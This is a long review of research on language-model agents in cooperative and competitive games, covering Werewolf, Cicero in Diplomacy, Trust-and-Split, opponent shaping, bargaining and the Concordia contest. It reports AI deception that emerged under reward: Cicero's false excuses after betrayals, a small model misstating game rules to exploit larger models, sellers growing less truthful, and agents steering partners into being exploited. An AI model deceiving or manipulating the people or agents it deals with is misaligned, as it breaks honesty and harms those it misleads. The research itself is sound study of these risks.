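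A related task from One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf, rewarded the agent for drawing votes away from the hidden werewolf and towards an innocent player of its choice. DeepSeek-7B became much better at this, while Qwen3-4B barely improved. Neither task rewarded the agent for telling the truth.

Influence is also of little use to an agent that has misjudged the situation. In a test that involved no training, the researchers told models playing the good side in Werewolf to write down whom they suspected, to plan how to sway the others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 12% when told only to plan its influence, 30% when told only to record its suspicions, and 34% with both. An agent that persuades the village to execute the wrong player does more damage than one the others ignore. Planning influence alone didn't lower the other four models' win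 rates, but all five did best with both instructions.

In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained every player on one side together. They rewarded players for identifying hidden roles and for moving the group's decisions in a useful direction, and used the win rate only as a check. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side went from winning about 10% of games to at least 95%. It also won 72% to 96% of games against nine other models playing the wolves. The intermediate rewards clearly improved play, which is consistent with Sarkar and colleagues' original argument.

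People who rated the Werewolf games without knowing which model had played gave the trained agents 2.5 out of 5 overall and the untrained ones 1.4. Scores for playing like a human rose less, from 1.6 to 2.0, and that difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion may increase an agent's influence without making what it says truer.

### Cicero: choosing a plan before speaking

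Cicero, the best-known earlier system for group negotiation, used almost no reward to train its language. Meta introduced it in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for cities and other sites called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all reveal their moves at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so nobody gets far without help, but no promise is binding.

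In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained a language model to imitate about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. They also gave the model an *intent*, which is the set of moves that the speaker and the listener are expected to make. Another model created the intents for the human games by guessing from each conversation what the two players were planning.

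During play, Cicero works in this order:

1. It predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses its own best move in response.
3. It picks a move that it would like its partner to make, from those the partner is likely to accept.
4. The language model writes messages that fit both moves. A plan to enter Bulgaria with the partner's support might produce "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
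5. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan, or seem likely to hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

To predict the other players, Cicero assumes that each one balances winning against playing as people usually do. Player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

U = u(πᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

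where u is the expected value of the policy, τᵢ is what a typical person would do after the same conversation, D measures how far the two differ, and λ sets how strongly habit counts. If England offers peace, τᵢ shifts towards a retreat, and so does the forecast. But if attacking would be much more profitable for England, u pulls the forecast back. Cicero can therefore doubt a promise without having to decide whether the message is a lie.

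Cicero used reinforcement learning only for its moves. It learned which positions and moves were valuable through self-play without dialogue, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Reward therefore influenced which plan a message had to fit and which messages the last filter removed. Unlike with Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, reward never trained the language model to write more persuasive sentences. This greatly reduced the danger of language drift, but Cicero needed a large archive of human conversation, which most tasks don't have.

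Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, using accounts that looked human. Its opponents were not told that they were facing an AI in those games. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful". Cicero based its messages on the move it planned to make at that moment. But its plan could change after it had described it, and message filters could stop it from saying anything.

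In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes an effect of Cicero's message filter. When Cicero planned to betray a player, any honest message would have given the plan away, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. In the next round it would often open with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players frequently forgave it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them too often.

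Cicero's excuse for its silence was false, and it had probably learned the excuse from people who had written the same thing after a silence. Tying messages to planned moves didn't prevent this, because the excuse was about the past, not a planned move. Cicero's messages were honest about what the designers had connected to its plans, and otherwise imitated what people write.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero in 24 further games, this time telling the human players that AI agents were taking part. Before each round of negotiation, the players recorded their intended moves. A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. It counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the listener made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan, and a commitment as broken if the speaker didn't make a move they had agreed to.

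| Speaker and listener | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. When the researchers checked a sample of the cases the program flagged, about four in five of the persuasion cases were real, but only about half of the broken commitments were, so the evidence on broken commitments is weaker.

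People put little trust in Cicero, even though it was relatively honest. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero, so some of their suspicion may have come from knowing they were dealing with a machine. They were also poor at spotting lies, catching five of the 45 that other people told them.

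Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It collected more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, by a wide margin as Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and a narrow one as Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

Talk seems to have contributed little to Cicero's success at Diplomacy. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies communicate and kept the others silent. Even the most useful form of communication gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Communication might matter more against people, who are easier to persuade than Cicero is. But in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, also attributes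 Cicero's skill to being trained on a great deal of Diplomacy and choosing good moves.

Cicero's forecasts may also help people spot deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) compares the moves in a player's proposal with the moves Cicero predicts, and treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deceit.

### Language models at the Diplomacy table

General language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, describes software that lets almost any model play the full game, including the negotiations. In their test, the model being studied always played France against six copies of a smaller model. Larger models generally scored higher.

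Negotiating did not always help the stronger player. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the game score without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 played more forcefully when it had no negotiated obligations to respect. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) similarly found that the earlier model o1 ended up with far fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed, although DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant drop.

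Most of the messages in *SPIN-Bench* were straightforward. Another language model labelled 1,864 of them and judged that, for every model tested, more than 98% matched the player's stated aims. By contrast, an account that Every published with the launch of its AI Diplomacy project describes o3 scheming and manipulating its rivals, while Claude often chose peace over winning. That account gives one observer's impressions of particular games. All of the models are now old, and none had learned from reward in Diplomacy itself, so their tactics came from their general training and their instructions.

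## Does training on individual reward make talking agents cooperate or exploit?

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models in games where each agent was rewarded only for its own points, although both would score more by cooperating. Every family of models they tried became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning. When they used a method that accounts for the partner's response, the models in most runs learned to cooperate and to retaliate against partners that did not.

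### Ten coins and two hidden hands

In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of each round, the game deals the players different hands from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player whose hand wins under the usual rules and 1 point to the other. Players see only their own hands, so a player with rock doesn't know whether a coin is worth 10 points to them because the partner has scissors, or 1 point because the partner has paper.

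Each player then sends one message, with no restriction on what it says. After that, both claim a number of coins at the same time. If one claims x and the other y, the first receives

10x / max(10, x + y)

coins. Claims that add up to ten or less are granted in full, and larger claims shrink in proportion. The game then shows both players both hands and both claims, so a lie about a hand comes to light before the next round.

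The players earn the most in total when the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That player gets 100 points and the other gets 0, and since each can expect to have the winning hand half the time, each averages 50 points a round. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Suppose that playing fair means telling the truth, then claiming ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one. The average points per round are then as follows, your own listed first:

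| | Partner plays fair | Partner claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| You play fair | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| You claim everything | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation to be greedy is tiny. A greedy player gains an extra 2.5 points a round on average, while its partner loses 25. The whole gain comes from rounds in which the greedy player has the losing hand and takes five coins worth 1 point each to itself and 10 each to its partner.

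### Greedy but honest

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One network played both sides, but each side's choices earned credit only for that side's points. They also used two games without talk. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the other, players divided hats, books and balls by writing down how many they wanted, and each knew what the items were worth to the other.

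In all three games, every model family ended up earning what two greedy agents earn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated more than greedy agents would at first, but training removed this tendency. Models without such training often lean towards cooperation in this game, as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found in 10 of 12 combinations of frontier model and prompt. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy agents before becoming greedy themselves. The Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without first doing better.

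In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the partner would claim all ten whatever it heard. The messages carried information, but neither agent had a use for it. Someone checking only whether the agents' statements were true would have found little wrong.

Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length, so knowing which round is last is probably not the cause of the greed. It could be a cause in principle, because nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players should be greedy in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

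A more likely cause is that ordinary training treats the partner's behaviour as fixed. Early in training, the partner's claims hardly depend on the agent's past behaviour, so an agent that claims the coins with a losing hand gains 5 points and loses nothing later. Both agents learn to do this, and once both are greedy, neither can gain by being the only one to stop.

### Deceiving a larger model

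Messages become useful to a greedy agent when its partner acts on them. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at its partner's expense, and the gap kept widening.

It did this partly by misstating the rules. In one kind of exchange, both players know that the learner holds scissors and GPT-OSS-120B holds rock. The learner says that scissors beat rock, so it values the coins more and its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B goes along with this. If both claimed everything, the learner would get 5 points and GPT-OSS-120B would get 50. If GPT-OSS-120B claims nothing, the learner gets 10 and GPT-OSS-120B gets 0.

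GPT-OSS-120B could have caught the lie, since any language model of its size has been trained on many statements that rock beats scissors. In a transcript that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning was about arithmetic, and it did not consider that its partner might be deceiving it. The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, which accepted a false account of which hand wins. That experiment was run only once, and the exploitation began after about 150 steps.

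The results show that a small model can learn to deceive a much larger one without being told to lie, when its only reward is its own points. Both partners were 2025 models running with little reasoning, so the results don't show how today's strongest models would fare. This deception resembles the watchman's red flag, which kept working as long as the archer's policy stayed fixed. A deployed model also stays fixed until its developer updates it, though it can work some things out within a conversation.

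### Bargaining over a price

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides independent evidence from another game with free talk. A buyer and a seller bargain over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's upper limit on the price is always above the seller's lower limit, so some price suits both. In each round, both send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two named prices. An agent's reward is its share of the gap between the two limits, or 0 if they never agree.

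The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B in one role while an untrained copy played the other. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap. Training the seller raised it by 35% with one algorithm and 47% with another. With the second algorithm, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

The trained agents also became less honest, according to GPT-5.2, which rated how truthful each agent was about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4. The score fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices because it depends on one model's judgement. GPT-5.2 also saw the offers, so some of the fall may reflect tougher offers rather than less truthful messages. In the transcript that Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare, the offers became much tougher after training,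 while the messages remained almost the same bland pleasantries.

When one network trained against itself as both buyer and seller, prices rose and the agents closed fewer deals. Their combined gain fell by up to 14% of the gap. This loss came from the missed deals, because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

The agents also remembered nothing from earlier bargains, so a buyer harmed by a seller's tactics could not hold them against the seller next time. In Trust-and-Split, agents can do this because they play successive rounds and see what their partner did after each one.

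### Making good treatment pay

To avoid greed, Piche and colleagues used a form of opponent shaping, a family of methods in which an agent chooses its behaviour by considering how it will change what the other agent learns to do.

The first such algorithm was LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the weights of the two agents' networks. Ordinary training changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), the first agent's expected reward against the partner as it is now. LOLA instead increases

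V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's own training is about to make. Because Δθ₂ depends on how the first agent behaves, the first agent can influence it. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. But the cost of the calculation grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for a large language model.

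Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced a method that needs less computation. They assume that the partner tends to choose actions that bring it high reward, so an agent can encourage an action by making it more rewarding for the partner. The agent should therefore treat the partner well after the partner helps it, and lower the partner's reward after the partner harms it. They also proved that LOLA, under certain conditions, follows a similar rule.

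In ordinary training, a choice in round t becomes more likely if its advantage Aₜ is positive, that is, if the agent did better from that round on than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Aₜ + βγ Bₜ (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …).

- Aₜ is the usual term, and it keeps the agent interested in its own points.
- Bₜ is the partner's advantage, measured in the same way.
- The sum in brackets measures how well the agent itself has been doing. Because γ is below 1, recent rounds count most.
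- β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, this is ordinary training.

The bracket is positive when the agent has been doing well, which makes choices that help the partner more likely, and negative when the agent has been doing badly, which makes choices that hurt the partner more likely.

In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues use β = 2 and γ = 0.96 and measure points in hundreds. Suppose an agent with the losing hand leaves all the coins to its partner. Ignoring later rounds, the agent gets 5 points fewer than if both agents had claimed everything, and its partner gets 50 more, so Aₜ = −0.05 and Bₜ = 0.5. Ordinary training would make this choice less likely.

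Now suppose the agent came out 30 points better than expected in the previous round, and ignore earlier ones. The added term is

2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × (0.96 × 0.3) ≈ 0.28.

The total is about 0.23, and the generous choice becomes more likely. If the agent had instead ended up 30 points worse off, the total would be about −0.33, and the choice would become much less likely. An agent trained this way remains self-interested, because the partner's points matter to it only as a way to reward or punish the partner.

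Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term vanishes once both agents play a Nash equilibrium. Two agents that always claim everything are already at a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not push them to claim less. It has to take effect earlier, while their behaviour still varies.

In tests with small networks, the method produced something close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also worked in a seven-player game where apples grow back only if players leave some nearby. The best of ten runs scored 1.63 in that game, where random play scores 0, and no rival method scored above 0.94. Agents could not talk freely in these games.

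### Reciprocity with language models

Piche and colleagues had to make two changes to train language models. First, they ran several games with the same random events and compared each result with the average of the others, much as He and colleagues replayed the same deals in hidden-role games. Second, the agent played about half of its games against an earlier copy of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest version.

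They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times, each with a different random seed. For comparison, they trained greedy agents to maximize their own points and cooperators to maximize the sum of both players' points. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
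| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators did almost perfectly with each other, but they had no defence against a greedy partner. Against one, they scored less than the 25 a fair player would get, so they must sometimes have claimed too few coins when they held the winning hand.

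The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners. They scored 26.2, which is 1.3 points less than if both sides had been greedy, and limited the greedy partners to 30.0. In one game, the partner claimed too many coins with a losing hand. The agent responded by claiming greedily in round 7, then returned to cooperating in round 9, after the partner had returned to cooperating.

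The agents were less considerate towards cooperators that never retaliated. These partners got 37.1 points against the agents, well below the 49.9 the agents got from each other. This follows from the method, which makes an agent kind to partners that would otherwise retaliate but gives it little reason to spare others.

Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new ones against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. Although this training was selfish, the new agents learned to cooperate. The scores in the table suggest that they did so because their partners made cooperation the highest-scoring response. A greedy agent earned 30.0 points a round against an Advantage Alignment agent, while two agents that reciprocated earned 41.6 each. The new agents' cooperation is the strongest result in the study, although they were copies of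 the same small model and started without any special skill at finding weaknesses.

Instructions alone did not work as well. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so fairly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the two splitting games. Copying a partner's last move is easy when there are only two moves, but in Trust-and-Split a player first has to work out whether a claim was fair, which depends on both hands.

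### What the result depends on

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average reward of agents playing against themselves, over three runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier copies as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matching games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
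| No added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Agents trained without the added term became greedy in all three games, which is good evidence that the term produces cooperation. Playing against earlier copies mattered only in the game of dividing hats, books and balls, and comparing matching games mattered only in Trust-and-Split. Because Trust-and-Split has hidden hands and free messages, its scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to any one choice, so the agent learns little from a noisy comparison.

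Two of the eight full runs in Trust-and-Split ended with greedy agents. The average score across all eight runs was 41.6 out of a maximum of 50. If the two greedy runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words during play no longer matched those the training program calculated. This made the updates go wrong, and the agents' language drifted until they often failed to follow the required format.

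The method also failed when Piche and colleagues applied it to Olmo3 7B, a language model about the same size as Qwen. They trained it on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps, and the output became malformed. They did not tune the settings for Olmo3, so the failure may reflect the training set-up more than the model's ability to learn to reciprocate.

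If the added term's strength β is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, training can favour agents that hurt both themselves and their partners, because a bad run for the agent multiplied by a loss for the partner makes the added term positive.

A more basic limit is that the training program has to know the partner's rewards to calculate Bₜ. The finished agent doesn't need them, but two companies training rival negotiators would have to share or estimate this information. Piche and colleagues also tested only two players at a time. With three or more, an agent that claims fewer coins to reward one partner may also benefit another that treated it badly.

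### Steering a partner into being exploited

Of the experiments here, agents could talk freely only in Trust-and-Split and the price bargaining. The next two used matrix games, where an agent only chooses between two moves.

An agent that can influence what its partner learns may use that influence to exploit the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained an agent to do this with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D" in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

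The method depends on the shaper updating less often than its partner. The agents play five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The partner uses ordinary reinforcement learning and updates its network after each game. The shaper updates only after all five, and it trains to maximise its total reward over the series. It can therefore learn to accept a loss in an early game if that changes the partner in a way that increases its reward in later games. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of each combination of moves, which shows how the partner's behaviour is changing, while the partner sees only the previous round.

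The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma ran from 0 to 4, as in the version by Leibo and colleagues. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and got 1 point each per round. A shaper got 3.96 points per round and its partner got 0.10. The partner learned to cooperate almost always while the shaper almost always defected, even though the partner would have got at least 1 point per round by always defecting.

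The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, then held steady for a while at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. By then the partner probably defected so rarely that it had few chances to learn that defecting earned a higher reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the final scores after training had stopped, so those scores don't show whether the partner would eventually have recovered.

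The shaper exploited partners that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though the least cooperative ones took longer to exploit. When an ordinary learner received a similar running count within each game, both agents still ended in mutual defection, so the count did not explain the shaper's success.

The same method also produced cooperation when cooperating earned the shaper the most points. In Stag Hunt, where both players get 4 points if both cooperate, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 because most pairs settled on the safe option. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, while its partner's payoffs stayed the same. The partner's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86. So a partner may gain or lose from being shaped, depending on which behaviour earns the shaper the most.

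This is clear evidence that a language model can steer another's learning through its moves alone, but it comes from one small model in very simple games. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that language would give agents other ways to influence each other, such as announcing intentions or negotiating before a move, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

Messages usually work by changing what a listener believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) models how a partner's beliefs change over several steps and trains an agent to shift them in whatever direction earns the agent reward. This can mean encouraging cooperation, concealing something or causing confusion. The method improved play in some controlled mixed-motive tests, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent could estimate future reward.

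### From extortion to cooperation

Two agents that each try to exploit the other's adaptability may end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small recurrent networks, which carry memory between rounds. The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and exchanged no messages.

Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents that did not learn. Each simple opponent had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out during the game.

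The learning agents came to cooperate with each other when they trained with this mixture of partners. They ended up in mutual defection when they trained only with other learners, or when they trained with the full mixture but received information about who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, and they tested each one separately.

1. An agent trained on the varied simple opponents learns to read its partner from the first few rounds and switch to the best reply. Its network doesn't change during the game, but its behaviour does.
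2. This makes it vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to draw out its cooperation while giving less in return.
3. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating more.

In their version of the game, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. An agent can extort its partner in this game by always defecting after the partner defects and cooperating 60% of the time after the partner cooperates. If the partner defects once, it gains 1 point immediately but loses 1.2 on average in the next round, because the agent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the partner and the chance of it falls from 60% to zero. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, although it then averages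 only 0.2 points a round while the agent averages 1.4.

When both agents play this way, each gets more reward by cooperating with the other, so training makes both more cooperative. This also explains why some versions failed. An agent that knows its partner's identity, or that meets only one kind of partner, does not need to adapt during a game, so the other agent cannot extort it.

The third step was less reliable than the first two. Weis and colleagues used two training methods. With the more standard one, pairs of extorting agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they then fell back into mutual defection. With both methods, agents reached cooperation when they trained with the full mixture of partners from the start.

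Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work for language models, which already adapt to what they read in a prompt and learn from varied data. The results from Trust-and-Split are consistent with part of this idea. Models that trained only against themselves became greedy, as the small networks did. Adding earlier copies of themselves as partners did not help without the Advantage Alignment term, but those copies were probably much more alike than opponents with random strategies. Neither study trained agents that could talk with a wide range of partners.

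## How well do language-model agents cooperate with partners they have not met?

Most of the agents described so far were tested in the same game they trained in, often with the same partner. A deployed language model is more likely to face an unfamiliar task alongside agents that someone else built, so it can rely only on what it learned beforehand and what it picks up during the task. Researchers call tests under these conditions zero-shot.

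### Five worlds and a game master

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, ran a contest of this kind with Google DeepMind and several universities. *Concordia Contest 2024*, the foundation's contest page, compares the worlds to tabletop role-playing games. The worlds run on software called Concordia, in which a game master run by a language model decides the result of each action a player attempts, tells the players what they notice and calculates the scores. In LIGHT, an engine with fixed rules decided what happened.

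Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the five worlds:

- **Pub coordination.** Friends choose a pub for the evening. They want to end up together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may close without everyone knowing.
- **Haggling.** Two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds.
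- **Strike.** Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but anyone who goes to work still earns that day's pay.
- **Alliance of villages.** Raiders threaten two villages. Their elders negotiate an alliance and also have to satisfy influential villagers at home.
- **Reality show.** Contestants play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and talk before they choose.

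Twenty-five teams submitted agents to the contest, all running on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024. The teams wrote the code around the model but did not train the model itself. Their code could store memories, do arithmetic or rephrase a situation before passing it to the model. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones, with different places, times, group sizes and partners.

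### In the majority and in the minority

The organisers tested each agent in two settings. In the first, most of the players were copies of the agent, and a few were background players that the organisers had written. In the second, most of the players were background players, and the agent joined them. Some background players were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.

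The strike requires different skills from an agent depending on whether it works mostly with copies of itself or joins a group of strangers. Copies of one agent can start a strike among themselves, but they have to keep it going when a stubborn colleague still turns up for work. A newcomer to a group already on strike has to notice what the others are doing and join in. An agent that does well only among its copies may depend on habits that strangers don't share, like the crewmates in *Among Us* who recognised each other by their silence.

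Some of the final scenarios also contained groups that offered no chance to cooperate. An agent that trusted everybody would have lost points there.

### What the contest found

The organisers rescaled the results so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but much lower in most. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline the organisers called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well as that baseline or worse.

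Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios labelled for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers also estimated each agent's separate abilities from its pattern of scores. The top agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the weakest agents stood out for failing to discourage antisocial behaviour.

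The finding about persuasion rests on indirect evidence. All the worlds except haggling are labelled as involving persuasion, so an agent that was good at everything except haggling could look like a good persuader. The analysis allowed for differences between the five worlds, but it did not include a check of whether particular remarks changed a listener's plans, like the one Wongkamjan and colleagues ran on Cicero. Persuasion in these worlds also mostly means talking others into something that benefits them too, such as joining the strike.

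Some of the low scores may have little to do with cooperation. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tailored their code to those scenarios. Smith and colleagues also found that the model sometimes lost track of its goal or produced nothing relevant.

Gemma 2 is far behind current models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 news lists a second version of the Concordia software, and *MindGames* (2026), by the organisers and participants of a NeurIPS 2025 competition, tests social reasoning in different games. There seem to be no published scores for newer models in the original five worlds. The contest therefore shows what a small 2024 model could do with help from clever code, and its lasting contribution is the design of the test.

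### People and models share an orchard

Unlike the contest, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) included people. The study put groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in the same simulated orchard, which has six apple trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each player's goal is to collect as many apples as possible. People saw the orchard on a screen, while the models read a written description of it.

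A bot that the players could not control strained the orchard by harvesting greedily throughout. One to three times per game, the program also removed apples at random, each with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Every group played all nine combinations of frequency and probability, from mildest to harshest. After each one, the models answered 20 questions about what had happened and kept the useful answers as memories.

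The researchers measured cooperative resilience, meaning how well a group keeps up its collective welfare through such shocks and recovers afterwards. They tracked apples, trees, equality and how often players got to eat, compared each with a baseline without shocks, and combined the four results ρ₁ to ρ₄ as

ρ = 4 / (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + 1/ρ₃ + 1/ρ₄).

One bad result lowers this score sharply, so a group can't make up for dead apple trees by sharing the last apples fairly. If three of the results are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the score is 0.57, while an ordinary average would be 0.81.

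People scored high in all nine versions, and talking helped them only a little. The models did much worse when they could not talk, and their scores fell steeply as the shocks grew. Talking improved their scores at every level of shock, but they still fell short of people and did badly when shocks were frequent and severe. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the models usually took it. In a longer game with slower regrowth, people kept about 60% of the trees alive. The researchers did not run the models in that game because the models had already stripped the orchard within the first 250 steps of the shorter one.

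Players had to mark each message as one of six types. Both people and models mostly reported what they could see. People asked more questions, and models used more of their messages to announce their own plans. Both groups rarely proposed joint strategies, made agreements or discussed them. Much of people's advantage must therefore have come from how they harvested rather than from negotiation, since they preserved the orchard nearly as well without messages.

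GPT-4 is also an old model, and part of the gap may arise because it read about the map instead of seeing it. The difference in questions is harder to explain this way, since a player with a poorer view of the map has more reason to ask.

### When the other side reacts late

The kind of reciprocity that Piche and colleagues trained into their agents depends on a partner noticing bad treatment and responding. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) tested what happens when the response comes late. Two copies of the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, played a 60-second Prisoner's Dilemma without exchanging messages. Each could change its move every second, but the change took effect and became visible to the other player after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay, and their only instruction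 was to maximise their own reward.

Delay makes defection temporarily profitable. A player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation. With a 5-second delay, a defector earns an extra 2 points a second until retaliation takes effect, gaining about 10 points. The agents worked this out themselves. One took its partner's failure to retaliate as a sign of patience and defected.

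Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, dropped substantially with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues explain the recovery by the agents' tendency to copy the other's last move but soon return to cooperating. They suggest that one defection set off a chain of late retaliations when the delay was moderate, and that such chains had less chance to build up when it was long. A simple simulation reproduced the pattern with an agent that copied its partner 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defected with a probability that grew with the delay.

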